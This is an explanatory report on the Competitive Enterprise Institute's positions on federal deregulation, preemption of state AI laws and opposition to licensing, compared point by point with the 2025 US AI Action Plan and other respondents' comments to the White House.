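# The Competitive Enterprise Institute and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

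## What did the White House ask, and who is CEI?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a non-profit think tank in Washington that argues for less government regulation. In February 2025 the White House invited the public to propose measures for an AI Action Plan, which would set out the second Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence. It published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. According to a second-hand account, CEI responded to the invitation in March by calling for deregulation and for federal law to override state rules on AI. CEI's own publications from before and after that month are more reliable evidence of what it wanted.

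### The order and the request

The plan resulted from a change of government. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It opens with AI's "promise and peril" and lists fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security among the dangers of irresponsible use. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Most of Biden's order concerned the agencies' own work, but according to the law firm Covington (2023), it also required developers of certain powerful models to report information to the government and put the models through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The legal basis for these requirements was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct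 private industry for national defence. Covington thought the requirements might not affect most AI systems, since they covered only models that posed a serious security risk and met set technical criteria.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is one of 78 in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Many accounts wrongly credit Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Its opening section says it "revokes certain existing AI policies", and Trump himself credited it in a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the operative part of Order 14179 treats Biden's order as already revoked, and in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump named Order 14148 as the order that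 revoked Biden's.

Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an action plan for doing so. They also had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order did not replace the testing and reporting duties that had lapsed, and it left any federal expectations of AI developers to the plan.

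The request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks the public for views, followed on 6 February 2025. An office that coordinates federal research on computing formally issued the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It acted for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which wanted to hear the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan. The notice lists about twenty possible topics, including chips, data centres, energy, export controls, intellectual property, and regulation and governance. State law is not among them, although respondents could raise any AI policy matter. They had until 15 March to submit no more than 15 pages.

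The request's wording favored lighter regulation. The plan was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation, and the notice describes Biden's order as having hampered it. CEI, which campaigns against regulation, could readily accept that premise. Because the administration had chosen its direction before the first comment arrived, later similarities between CEI's views and the Action Plan don't by themselves show that CEI influenced it.

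Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, said in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that the administration looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas". Formally, OSTP committed only to taking comments into consideration. Responding was voluntary, respondents paid their own costs, and no response could form a contract with the government. An agency that makes a binding regulation by the usual procedure has to answer significant comments, but an agency that issues a request for information (RFI) does not. Each respondent also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". A passage in the plan that resembles one group's proposal may therefore come from that group, from any of several others that asked for the same thing, or from officials who already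 held that view.

### Ten thousand responses

The law firm Mintz (2025) reported a count of 8,755 comments on 21 March, and noted that federal override of state AI laws was among the issues under discussion. The coordination office of the research programme NITRD ran the exercise. NITRD's official collection, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 submissions, even after staff removed duplicates and unresponsive material. OSTP published them on 24 April 2025, according to a client alert on the legal news site Mondaq. In a White House statement, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, took the "huge volume" of comments as a sign of deep public interest in AI.

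The number of submissions is a poor measure of how much policy advice OSTP received. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, used AI to help sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313, or about 93 per cent. Around 40 per cent of those were anonymous or bore an obvious pseudonym, and more than 90 per cent were extremely short, negative in tone and without substance. Some 95 per cent concerned copyright, and many of these discussed its effects on artists. IFP found 721 submissions from organisations, which it judged the most likely to contain substantive ideas. (The two groups add up to 34 fewer than the total.) Its software extracted 4,784 recommendations, but that count depends on how an AI model separates one recommendation from the next.

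Many respondents shared CEI's interest in regulation, and "standards and regulation" was one of the three most popular topics. The other two were infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. IFP found that think tanks tended to concentrate on security and export controls, while trade associations and the developers of the most advanced models leaned towards deregulation. On that point CEI was closer to industry than to the typical think tank. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, highlighted respondents including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have far more at stake commercially than a research institute.

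### The Competitive Enterprise Institute

Fred L. Smith Jr., a libertarian writer, founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984. CEI's *Our Mission* gives its purpose as "to reform America's unaccountable regulatory state". Staff publish studies, brief members of Congress, testify at hearings and file comments on proposed rules. They also go to court, which few think tanks do. By CEI's account, its petition led the Department of Energy to loosen efficiency rules for dishwashers in 2020, and CEI intervened to defend the change when environmental groups and California sued to stop it. Outside Washington, CEI is probably best known for opposing climate policy. It took up AI more recently, already holding that market discipline protects consumers better than regulation does in fast-changing industries, and that regulation tends to entrench favoured firms.

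That view does not make CEI a reliable ally of any one president. In its *CEI Achievement Report* (2025), written for supporters, CEI takes credit for much of the Trump administration's deregulation but also accuses Trump of throwing world trade into disarray with his tariffs.

CEI reports that in its 2025 fiscal year it took in $13.15 million from individuals, foundations and corporations, had a total income of $13.3 million and spent $9.6 million. It accepts no government grants or contracts and has no endowment. It does not publish a list of donors, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists Google, Facebook, Ford, Comcast and the tobacco company Altria among its past corporate donors. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, build AI and have an obvious interest in how governments regulate it. However, InfluenceWatch's sources on CEI date from 2021 or earlier,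 so they don't show whether either company was funding CEI while the White House was preparing the Action Plan.

Grantable's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a tally of US tax returns, records $24.2 million in grants to CEI between 2021 and 2024. More than half came through DonorsTrust and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program, which pass on gifts from donors who need not appear in the public record. The filings therefore provide little evidence that funding explains CEI's position on AI. The position also follows fairly easily from what CEI has argued about other industries for forty years.

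Jessica Melugin and Clyde Wayne Crews, who usually goes by Wayne, did most of the speaking for CEI on AI in 2025. Melugin directed its Center for Technology and Innovation, a post she has since left, and also worked on antitrust, online privacy and social media. In April 2025 she testified on AI regulation before a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee. Crews is CEI's fellow in regulatory studies and approaches AI through his work on how government regulates. He writes *Ten Thousand Commandments*, a yearly survey of federal rules, which put the cost of regulation in 2024 at $2.155 trillion, or about $16,000 for a typical household. That estimate does not account for the benefits of regulation. Crews also coined the term "regulatory dark matter" for the guidance documents, memoranda and letters that agencies use to steer businesses without making a formal rule.

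### What CEI told OSTP in 2022

CEI had written to OSTP about AI before. In 2022 the Biden administration also asked for comments, as it updated the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. Ryan Nabil, then a research fellow at CEI, replied on 4 March, almost nine months before ChatGPT was released. His comment has little of the alarm about regulation found in CEI's later work.

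Many of Nabil's (2022) proposals in *RFI Response* called for the government to do more, or to do its existing work better. He wanted agencies to track which research grants produced results, and to release public, non-sensitive data, such as climate records, in a form suitable for training AI, because start-ups could not afford to build their own datasets. His main proposal was a federal "regulatory sandbox", in which a company may test a new product for a limited time under lighter rules while the regulator watches and learns. Britain's financial regulator had opened the first such scheme for financial technology. Nabil saw that the model would need changes for AI. Universities with no product to sell gain little from lighter rules, so he suggested offering participants computing power instead.

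Nabil asked for an "adaptable and light-touch" approach to regulation and warned against applying the same transparency mandates to every industry. His example was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease well, but its designers could not explain how. Nabil argued that requiring an explanation would sacrifice accuracy where it matters most. He accepted, however, that research policy might put transparency first in criminal justice, law enforcement and human resources. States have since made rules for AI in areas including hiring. Nabil did not mention licensing or ask Washington to override state AI laws. Neither was yet an active issue in federal AI policy.

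### Three terms

*Permissionless innovation* is the principle that anyone may release a new technology without prior approval, and that the law deals with harms as they appear. Under this principle, a company could sell an AI tutoring service without asking any agency. If the company cheated its customers, regulators and courts would step in afterwards, under the consumer protection law that applies to every other business. Supporters reason that nobody can foresee most uses of a new technology, so a regulator who must approve each one will block good products along with bad. Critics usually object that some harms are too large or too hard to reverse to be remedied afterwards. Nabil's sandbox was more cautious, because a company would still have had to apply for a place.

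*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Suppose a state requires employers who screen job applicants with AI to tell the applicants and have the software checked for bias. If Congress passes a law that preempts such rules, the state can no longer enforce them, even if Congress puts nothing in their place. An executive order cannot displace state law without a statute behind it. The federal government can also make funding depend on what a state does, which leaves the state's law in force. Preemption is an awkward cause for CEI, whose president, Kent Lassman, writes of moving decisions from regulatory agencies to "individuals, families, and local communities". CEI's answer, in comments it filed with the Justice Department in September 2025, was that companies often apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, so one state ends up regulating the whole country.

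A *licensing regime* requires a developer to get the government's approval before building or releasing an AI system, just as a company in the United States may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Biden's order required developers to test and report, but they did not have to wait for permission. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not require approval either. It asks companies to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and companies may decline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Crews welcomed the absence of licensing but was uneasy that officials would now decide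 which models count as "frontier" and which companies count as "trusted partners".

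## What did CEI want the government to do about AI?

### The March filing

The text of CEI's reported March filing has not been found, so its length, signatories and exact requests are unknown. Its absence from the government's collection would not show that CEI filed nothing, because NITRD removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions before publishing the rest. In the technology and antitrust pages of its achievement report for the year, CEI mentions Melugin's April testimony and several comments to federal agencies, but no March filing. That omission proves little, because those pages also leave out a comment on AI regulation that the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) sent to OSTP on 27 October.

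CEI's statements from January and April 2025 are a fair indication of its views in March. They support most of the second-hand account, showing that CEI wanted light regulation, opposed licensing and favoured preemption. The phrase "permissionless innovation" does not appear in the January agenda or Melugin's prepared testimony, although the idea is present throughout both. CEI used the phrase that June, when it led a coalition asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to apply the principle to prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of elections and other events.

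### What CEI asked of Congress

In January 2025, before the White House asked for comments on the Action Plan, CEI published *Free to Prosper*, a set of proposals for the new Congress. Its two-page chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), urged Congress to demand evidence before anyone regulates AI, resist sweeping AI legislation and refuse to create a federal AI agency.

Under the evidence requirement, a regulator would have to show that a problem exists, define the outcome it wants, identify alternative solutions, and rank them by cost-effectiveness and net benefit to society. To regulate software that screens job applicants, for example, it would first have to show that the software turns away qualified people, and then compare a new rule with alternatives such as stricter enforcement of existing discrimination law.

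CEI opposed licensing and any other mandatory approval of AI models before release because, it argued, such requirements burden start-ups, open-source developers and smaller companies most. It preferred to rely on existing regulators and update their rules. It also opposed an international AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it thought would undermine US sovereignty.

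CEI devoted one sentence to preemption, writing that when states pass "sweeping anti-innovation laws", Congress "should consider ways to pre-empt them". It did not define such laws, but the chapter's reading list includes an article opposing California's SB 1047 by James Broughel, one of CEI's AI experts. That bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. CEI's wording could have left narrower state laws in force.

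Three months later CEI made a broader request, which was not limited to sweeping laws. *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, a prepared statement of 2 April 2025, dealt mostly with antitrust, the law against monopolies and anticompetitive mergers. In an aside, Melugin encouraged Congress to preempt the "growing patchwork" of state AI rules, adding that this was "a whole other hearing". When a member later asked what role Congress should play in governing AI, she replied that the biggest thing it could do was consider preemption, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

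Melugin's antitrust argument contains CEI's general case against regulating a technology early. She argued that enforcers are no better than anyone else at predicting the future. The government pursued its suit against IBM for 13 years before abandoning it, and she thought new products had made many of its charges against Microsoft moot. She saw healthy competition in AI because OpenAI, a newcomer, led much larger companies in chatbots, and those companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year. She also warned that blocking mergers would deprive start-ups of money, since many investors back them in the hope that a large firm will buy them.

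Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat who had been removed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the month before and was contesting it, gave a counterexample at the same hearing. The FTC had sued to stop Nvidia, which supplies AI chips, from buying the chip designer Arm. The companies dropped the deal, which had valued Arm at $40 billion, and by the morning of the hearing Arm was worth $114 billion. Bedoya argued that this showed enforcement keeps essential technology open to start-ups. It is weak evidence, because investors bid up chip companies generally in those years. The Open Markets Institute (2025), which campaigns against monopoly, took Bedoya's side in its own response to OSTP and proposed an alternative plan based on fairer markets.

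### The case for preemption

CEI gave only part of the reasoning for preemption in these documents, and other free-market groups supplied the rest. Those groups start from the fact that AI services cross state lines, as Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, argued in its March response to OSTP. A developer that puts a chatbot online reaches customers in all fifty states and may have to comply with the law in each.

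Differing laws then multiply the cost of compliance. If five states required an audit of hiring software and each defined bias differently, the developer would have to either pay for five audits or design the product for the strictest state. Much of the cost is fixed either way, so a company with ten employees would pay nearly as much as Google, with far less revenue to cover it. Melugin warned the subcommittee of "50-plus different regulatory regimes", a hurdle that Chinese developers do not face. She cited the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a precedent and said it had hurt small companies most.

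Neil Chilson, of the free-market Abundance Institute (2025), objected more to what state laws targeted than to how many there were, though his organisation's first AI recommendation to OSTP was to stem the flow of conflicting state laws. He told the hearing that states were regulating general-purpose models, which have millions of uses, and expecting developers to ensure that nobody could ever use one to cause harm. He argued that nobody could comply with such a rule or enforce it. His description overstates what even SB 1047 would have required, which was reasonable care against catastrophic harms. His argument also does not apply to state laws about particular uses, such as a duty on employers to tell applicants that software is screening them.

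The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, made the constitutional argument. In comments to a congressional working group, it argued that states must not usurp Congress's authority by dictating the terms of interstate commerce. CEI did not make this argument about AI in its January chapter or its April testimony. It did make the argument that September when it asked for federal intervention against state climate disclosure laws, according to its *Regulatory Comments*. The argument establishes that Congress may override state AI laws, but not that it should. Congress has the same power over insurance and leaves most insurance regulation to the states.

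### Would preemption leave a gap?

CEI wanted Congress to override state AI laws without passing sweeping legislation of its own. That would leave many uses of AI with no rules written for them at any level of government. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed overriding state laws for this reason. Its response to the Action Plan, *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, called for binding federal safeguards.

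Melugin argued that existing law already covers most of the harm. She told the subcommittee that fraud is still fraud when the culprit uses AI, and that price fixing is still price fixing whether competitors meet in a smoky room or use an algorithm. This reasoning works well for old offences committed with new tools, but less well for a case raised at the House Judiciary Committee hearing. Landlords across a city may let the same software recommend their rents, and so raise them together without speaking to each other. The Justice Department had sued one supplier, RealPage, but Bedoya explained that the software lets competitors avoid the open collusion on which antitrust cases traditionally rest.

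He also described a call-centre worker in Pascagoula, Mississippi. Software that transcribed her calls made errors because of her Gulf Coast accent, and she lost marks for them. She wondered whether she was training her own replacement. Bedoya wanted a workplace privacy law and limits on automated management, because he thought only workers with a union had much protection. Such a state law would fill a gap in existing law, which is the condition *Free to Prosper* sets for new regulation. Melugin was open to some regulation, so long as lawmakers went case by case. She accepted that Congress might consider privacy legislation and said she did not expect AI to escape regulation altogether.

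Melugin wanted the FTC to pursue measurable economic harm and stop treating size as an offence. Her position is consistent, but relying on existing law also requires an agency that remains willing and able to bring the cases she considers legitimate. Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that the administration was crippling the FTC, the agency best placed to act on AI.

She acknowledged that state legislators are well-intentioned, saying they "see that Congress isn't moving on this" and want to do something. The Abundance Institute wrote more sceptically of states scrambling to fill "perceived regulatory gaps". If federal inaction is the cause, a federal standard would remove much of the reason for state laws, but preemption alone would leave the demand for them in place.

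R Street's alternative was a "learning period moratorium", which would limit new federal and state AI mandates while lawmakers watched how the technology developed. A temporary limit is easier to defend than permanent preemption, since Congress would have to revisit the subject. But it would also give lawmakers less to learn from, because they discover how a rule works partly by watching a state try it. Chilson gave an example when he praised Utah's AI law, which sets up a "learning laboratory" where companies can get relief from regulation while officials study their products, much like the sandbox Nabil had proposed for CEI in 2022. One mental wellness app for teenagers went through the laboratory, which led to proposed legislation on such apps. Chilson thought the federal government could copy the scheme.

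### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing first object that it causes delay. Melugin told the subcommittee that American companies had held back popular AI products from Europe because they were unsure they could comply with its rules. Europeans got these products late, if at all. A licensing system would impose a similar wait on every new model. But delay is a loss only when the product is good. Making drugs wait for approval holds back useful ones but also keeps dangerous ones off the market, and counting late products doesn't show which effect is larger.

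Her broader comparison with Europe is less persuasive. She noted that eight of the ten most valuable technology companies were American and none was European. But Europe had fallen behind well before the GDPR took effect in 2018 or the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so those laws cannot explain most of the difference. Adam Thierer of R Street drew a similar lesson from American history in testimony to Congress. He said that the internet was "born free" because Congress chose light regulation in the 1990s, and that by 2022 the digital economy supported 8.9 million jobs. This history shows that enormous growth can accompany light regulation, but not how much of the growth light regulation caused or that AI carries the same risks as early websites.

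Licensing may also protect incumbents. A large company can employ a team of lawyers to win approval, while the next important product may come from "someone's garage", as Melugin put it. Open-source developers would find it even harder, since many give their models away and have no revenue to pay for an application. Congress could meet much of this objection by licensing only the most powerful models, which cost far more than a garage start-up can afford. But any delay would still affect small companies that build on those models, and a threshold based on today's technology could soon be out of date. The Reason Foundation's *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan*, another free-market response to OSTP, stressed that AI's path is hard to foresee, so regulators write rules from knowledge that is soon outdated.

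Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out at the hearing that technology executives had asked for regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in 2023 that he wanted to work with the government to keep AI from going wrong. Johnson asked Melugin what had changed, but the exchange turned into a dispute over whether she was a lobbyist, and she never answered. CEI could have used Johnson's example to support its own case, because an established company has reason to welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

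If regulators cannot predict what a new model will do, its developer may not be able to either, which weakens CEI's argument from foresight. Uncertainty by itself favours neither release nor delay, so the choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the damage. Permissionless innovation suits a tutoring service, because if the service is faulty, the company can withdraw it and refund its customers. Bedoya described a harder case, in which a company trains a model on confidential records by mistake and cannot simply delete the files afterwards, as it could have done twenty years ago. He compared this to asking a congressman to unlearn his face. Chilson replied that a trained model contains none of its training data and holds something closer to an imprecise memory. That is too reassuring, since researchers have got language models to repeat parts of their training data word for word.

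Some respondents to OSTP were concerned about larger dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025), an advocacy group, wanted powerful systems to be reliable and to stay under human control. In *Free to Prosper*, CEI called fears of an "AI apocalypse" highly speculative. It accepted that long-term risks deserve monitoring, and thought national security agencies would often be best equipped to deal with bad actors. But its evidence requirement suits harms that appear gradually and can be measured, such as errors in hiring. If a regulator must demonstrate an "actual, measurable problem" before acting, it may be unable to act against a single irreversible disaster until the disaster has happened. CEI could avoid this by accepting test results as evidence, but the chapter does not discuss the possibility.

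The Consumer Choice Center, a committed supporter of permissionless innovation, opposed requiring approval or licensing before launch in its *Comment on the Request for Information*, except in rare cases such as military uses. Other forms of oversight would not require developers to wait for a licence. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) emphasised technical standards and evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Government Technology, a trade publication, reported a call for outside national security audits of advanced AI.

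Melugin had opposed the testing rules in Biden's order, partly because they had gone through neither Congress nor the courts. She said she would not have supported imposing them that way even if she had agreed with them. That objection would not apply to a testing requirement that Congress enacted.

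## Where does the Action Plan follow CEI's position, and where does it depart from it?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) rejects licensing, as CEI does, and includes much of the federal deregulation CEI wanted. Like CEI, it criticizes state laws, but it does not ask Congress to preempt them. CEI's staff objected most to the parts that would expand the government's role in exports, infrastructure and standards.

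The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each lists recommended actions, usually with a lead agency. The recommendations bind nobody until an agency acts on them. Mondaq's legal summary, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, noted that the plan introduces no new laws or regulatory mandates.

The table compares these recommendations with CEI's January 2025 agenda for Congress, Melugin's April testimony, CEI's October comments to OSTP, and the statements staff made in their own names in *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*. It omits the March filing because the text is unavailable.

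| Issue | CEI or its staff | Action Plan, July 2025 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Demand evidence before regulating; rely on existing regulators (agenda, January) | Ask the public which rules hinder AI; have agencies revise or repeal them | Mostly |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | End hostility to mergers and to size (Melugin, April) | Review past investigations and orders that burden AI | Partly |
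| State AI laws | Congress should preempt them (Melugin, April; CEI, October) | Limit some federal funding to states with burdensome laws; have the communications regulator review state laws | Similar aim, weaker means |
| Licensing | No mandatory approval before release (agenda, January) | No approval before release | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Security agencies often best placed to handle bad actors (agenda, January); no wider role for NIST (Crews, July) | A centre within NIST tests advanced models with their developers | Partly |
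| Exports | No subsidies (Crews and Young, July) | Federal help in selling packages of American AI abroad | No |
| Data centres | No federal steering of sites (Crews, July); permitting reform for all industries (Lambermont, July) | Federal land and faster permits for data centres | Partly |
| International rules | No global AI regulator (agenda, January); no push for common standards (Young, July) | Oppose burdensome rules; promote American approaches in standards bodies | Partly |

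### Federal deregulation

The plan's first recommendation is another request for information. In February the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had invited ideas on any AI policy, but the new request would cover only federal regulations that hold AI back. OSTP (2025) issued it on 26 September, and CEI's October comments responded to it.

The White House budget office, OMB, would work with every agency to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI. The review extends beyond formal regulations to guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements, which Crews calls regulatory dark matter. It would cover, for example, an agency letter advising hospitals how to check diagnostic software, even if hospitals didn't have to follow the advice.

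The plan includes the review that CEI could be expected to want, but it does not explain how to tell a necessary hindrance from an unnecessary one. It also lacks the evidence requirement that CEI's January agenda would have applied to new rules. *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson and Smith, 2025), written for the Abundance Institute, had made a similar proposal that officials ask whether a rule reduces a significant, demonstrated risk and which beneficial uses it would delay.

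The plan also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies could try out AI tools quickly if they agreed to share their data and results. The White House's reason is that large organisations, especially in healthcare, are slow to adopt AI, partly because they distrust the technology and partly because the rules are complicated. Writing for CEI in 2022, Nabil had also proposed a federal sandbox.

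On antitrust, the plan calls for a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure that none advances a theory of liability that "unduly" burdens AI. It also calls for officials to look for past orders and settlements to modify or set aside. Melugin thought this was smart because such cases could undermine investment in AI.

In October the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the review but asked for changes to two policies that the plan does not mention. One is the 2023 Merger Guidelines, in which the FTC and the Justice Department explain how they assess mergers. The guidelines lowered the level of market concentration that triggers antitrust action. CEI wanted the agencies to reconsider them, although Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chairman, had confirmed in February 2025 that they would stay in effect. OMB's wider review of guidance could cover them.

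CEI also wanted new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The antitrust agencies had withdrawn the old ones in December 2024 without replacing them, and CEI argued that AI companies could no longer tell which partnerships the government would accept. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, but CEI thought it too narrow for AI safety and security. It proposed a 90-day comment period and public hearings before the FTC drafted the new guidelines. CEI usually wants less agency guidance, but it reasoned that antitrust law is so vague that companies need to know how officials will apply it.

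### State laws

The White House agreed with CEI that state rules could hold AI back, but wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define which laws would count as prudent or burdensome.

Colorado's AI law shows how much the federal government's choice of method matters. The state passed it in 2024 to make companies more open and accountable when they use AI in crucial decisions about people, such as hiring.

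If Congress preempted such laws, Colorado could not opt out. An employer accused of breaking the state's law could ask a court to dismiss the case, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a senator who opposed one such proposal complained that it would block state laws automatically and offer no alternative.

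Under a funding condition, employers would still have to comply with Colorado's law, but the state might lose federal money. The Senate Commerce Committee emphasised that states would have a choice when it explained a proposal to offer them a share of $500 million for AI if they stopped enforcing certain AI laws for ten years. States that declined the money could keep enforcing those laws. The pressure on a state depends on how much money is at stake. Colorado would be unlikely to repeal a popular law to keep a small research grant, but it might do so for hundreds of millions of dollars in broadband funding.

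The Constitution also requires such conditions to be clear in advance, related to the purpose of the grant, and not coercive. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that threatening all of a state's Medicaid funding was coercive. An agency has less freedom than Congress because it needs statutory authority for any condition it adds. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union warned in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* that changing the terms of existing grants could raise serious constitutional issues.

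A review by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services and broadcasting, would not by itself change Colorado's law. The FCC would have to find that the law interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934, issue an order overriding the law, and persuade the courts that Congress had authorized this. That would be difficult with a law on hiring decisions, which has little to do with communications. State rules on AI-generated phone calls or political advertisements would be more likely targets. Any such attempt could start legal and political battles with states such as California and New York, according to Radio Ink's *Trump Administration Eyes FCC Power Over State AI Laws*.

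The Action Plan uses the funding condition and the FCC review. Agencies with "AI-related discretionary funding" would consider a state's regulatory climate and limit awards if its rules might make the money less effective. The White House justifies this by saying that burdensome rules waste federal funds. Under a narrow reading, Colorado might lose a grant for using AI in job centres, because its law would govern that use, but not a grant for research on new materials. Under a broad reading, any AI law could count against a state in any programme with some connection to AI. Bloomberg Government reported a concern that agencies might include broadband funding, which would give them much more leverage over states. Venzke thought the broad reading would also strengthen the states' case in court.

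The plan does not recommend a preemption statute. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, described it as an executive-led strategy that relies little on Congress. When Trump launched the plan, he went further and called for a "single federal standard" in place of fifty sets of state rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*. A funding condition cannot create a single standard, because states can give up the money and keep their own laws, which companies must still obey.

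Melugin nevertheless said the administration was moving in the right direction on state regulation. The plan's exception for prudent state laws fits CEI's January agenda, which objected only to "sweeping" state laws, better than it fits Melugin's broader request in April. But in October CEI was still urging OSTP to press Congress for a uniform federal framework. It called preemption probably the best thing Congress could do for AI, and by then it was also arguing that much of AI is interstate commerce and so a federal matter under the Constitution.

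### Licensing and model evaluation

Under the plan, a developer would not need government approval to release a model. The White House wrote that the decision whether and how to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer", in a passage supporting open models, which anyone may download and modify. Start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, and organisations with sensitive data can run them without sending the data elsewhere. CEI had opposed licensing partly to protect open-source developers.

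The plan assigns model testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI would work with developers to find out whether the most advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The White House reasoned that American models are ahead, so their risks indicate what capabilities foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also check foreign systems for hidden back doors, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

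The plan neither requires American developers to take part in testing nor gives CAISI the power to block a release. If a test showed that a model could help design a pathogen, CAISI could warn the developer, but the developer would decide what to do, whereas a licensing authority could refuse permission to release the model.

The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Supporters of licensing often use the same premise, but the White House proposed funding research on how models work and how to control them. It also suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which fits Melugin's argument that existing law already covers most harms.

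Two recommendations come closer to regulation. Under one, federal agencies would buy large language models only from companies that ensure their models are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". A company could still release a model that failed this standard, but would lose government business. Friedler (2025), in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a collection by scholars at the Brookings Institution, called the provision remarkably heavy-handed for a document largely about removing regulation. Melugin was milder, considering it reasonable to remove "superfluous 'woke' aspects" from AI but asking who would separate bias from minority opinion.

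The plan would also require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted this requirement enforced because AI could help malicious people make pathogens. The measure controls the materials needed to make them and does not restrict the release of AI models.

### What CEI's staff disliked

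Melugin called the plan a "mixed bag" and warned that parts of it could create more red tape. She thought the administration overestimated what officials can predict and fund efficiently. In April, she had similarly doubted the foresight of antitrust enforcers.

Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages of American AI hardware, models, software and applications to sell abroad. The Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, and several other agencies would help arrange the deals. The White House argued that countries unable to get American AI would come to depend on America's rivals instead.

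Crews objected to subsidising exports through the bank. Ryan Young, CEI's senior economist, thought companies might find it more profitable to seek the bank's support than to design better technology. He expected this "corporate welfare" to slow innovation and hand America's advantage to China, the outcome the White House wanted to avoid. Whether he is right depends on how much money is involved and who gets it, which the plan doesn't specify. Cameron Kerry, in the same Brookings collection as Friedler, thought an all-or-nothing American package would add to worries about dependence among the many governments that want some control over their own AI.

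In the Action Plan, the White House complained that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation. This is close to CEI's January position against a global regulator, but Young compared the plan's approach to the European Union's harmonisation of rules, which he said had locked the continent into USB-C connectors. The comparison is a little unfair because the EU made its common charger compulsory, while the plan only recommends advocacy in international bodies. Still, a voluntary standard can also outlast the technology it was meant for if enough customers insist on it.

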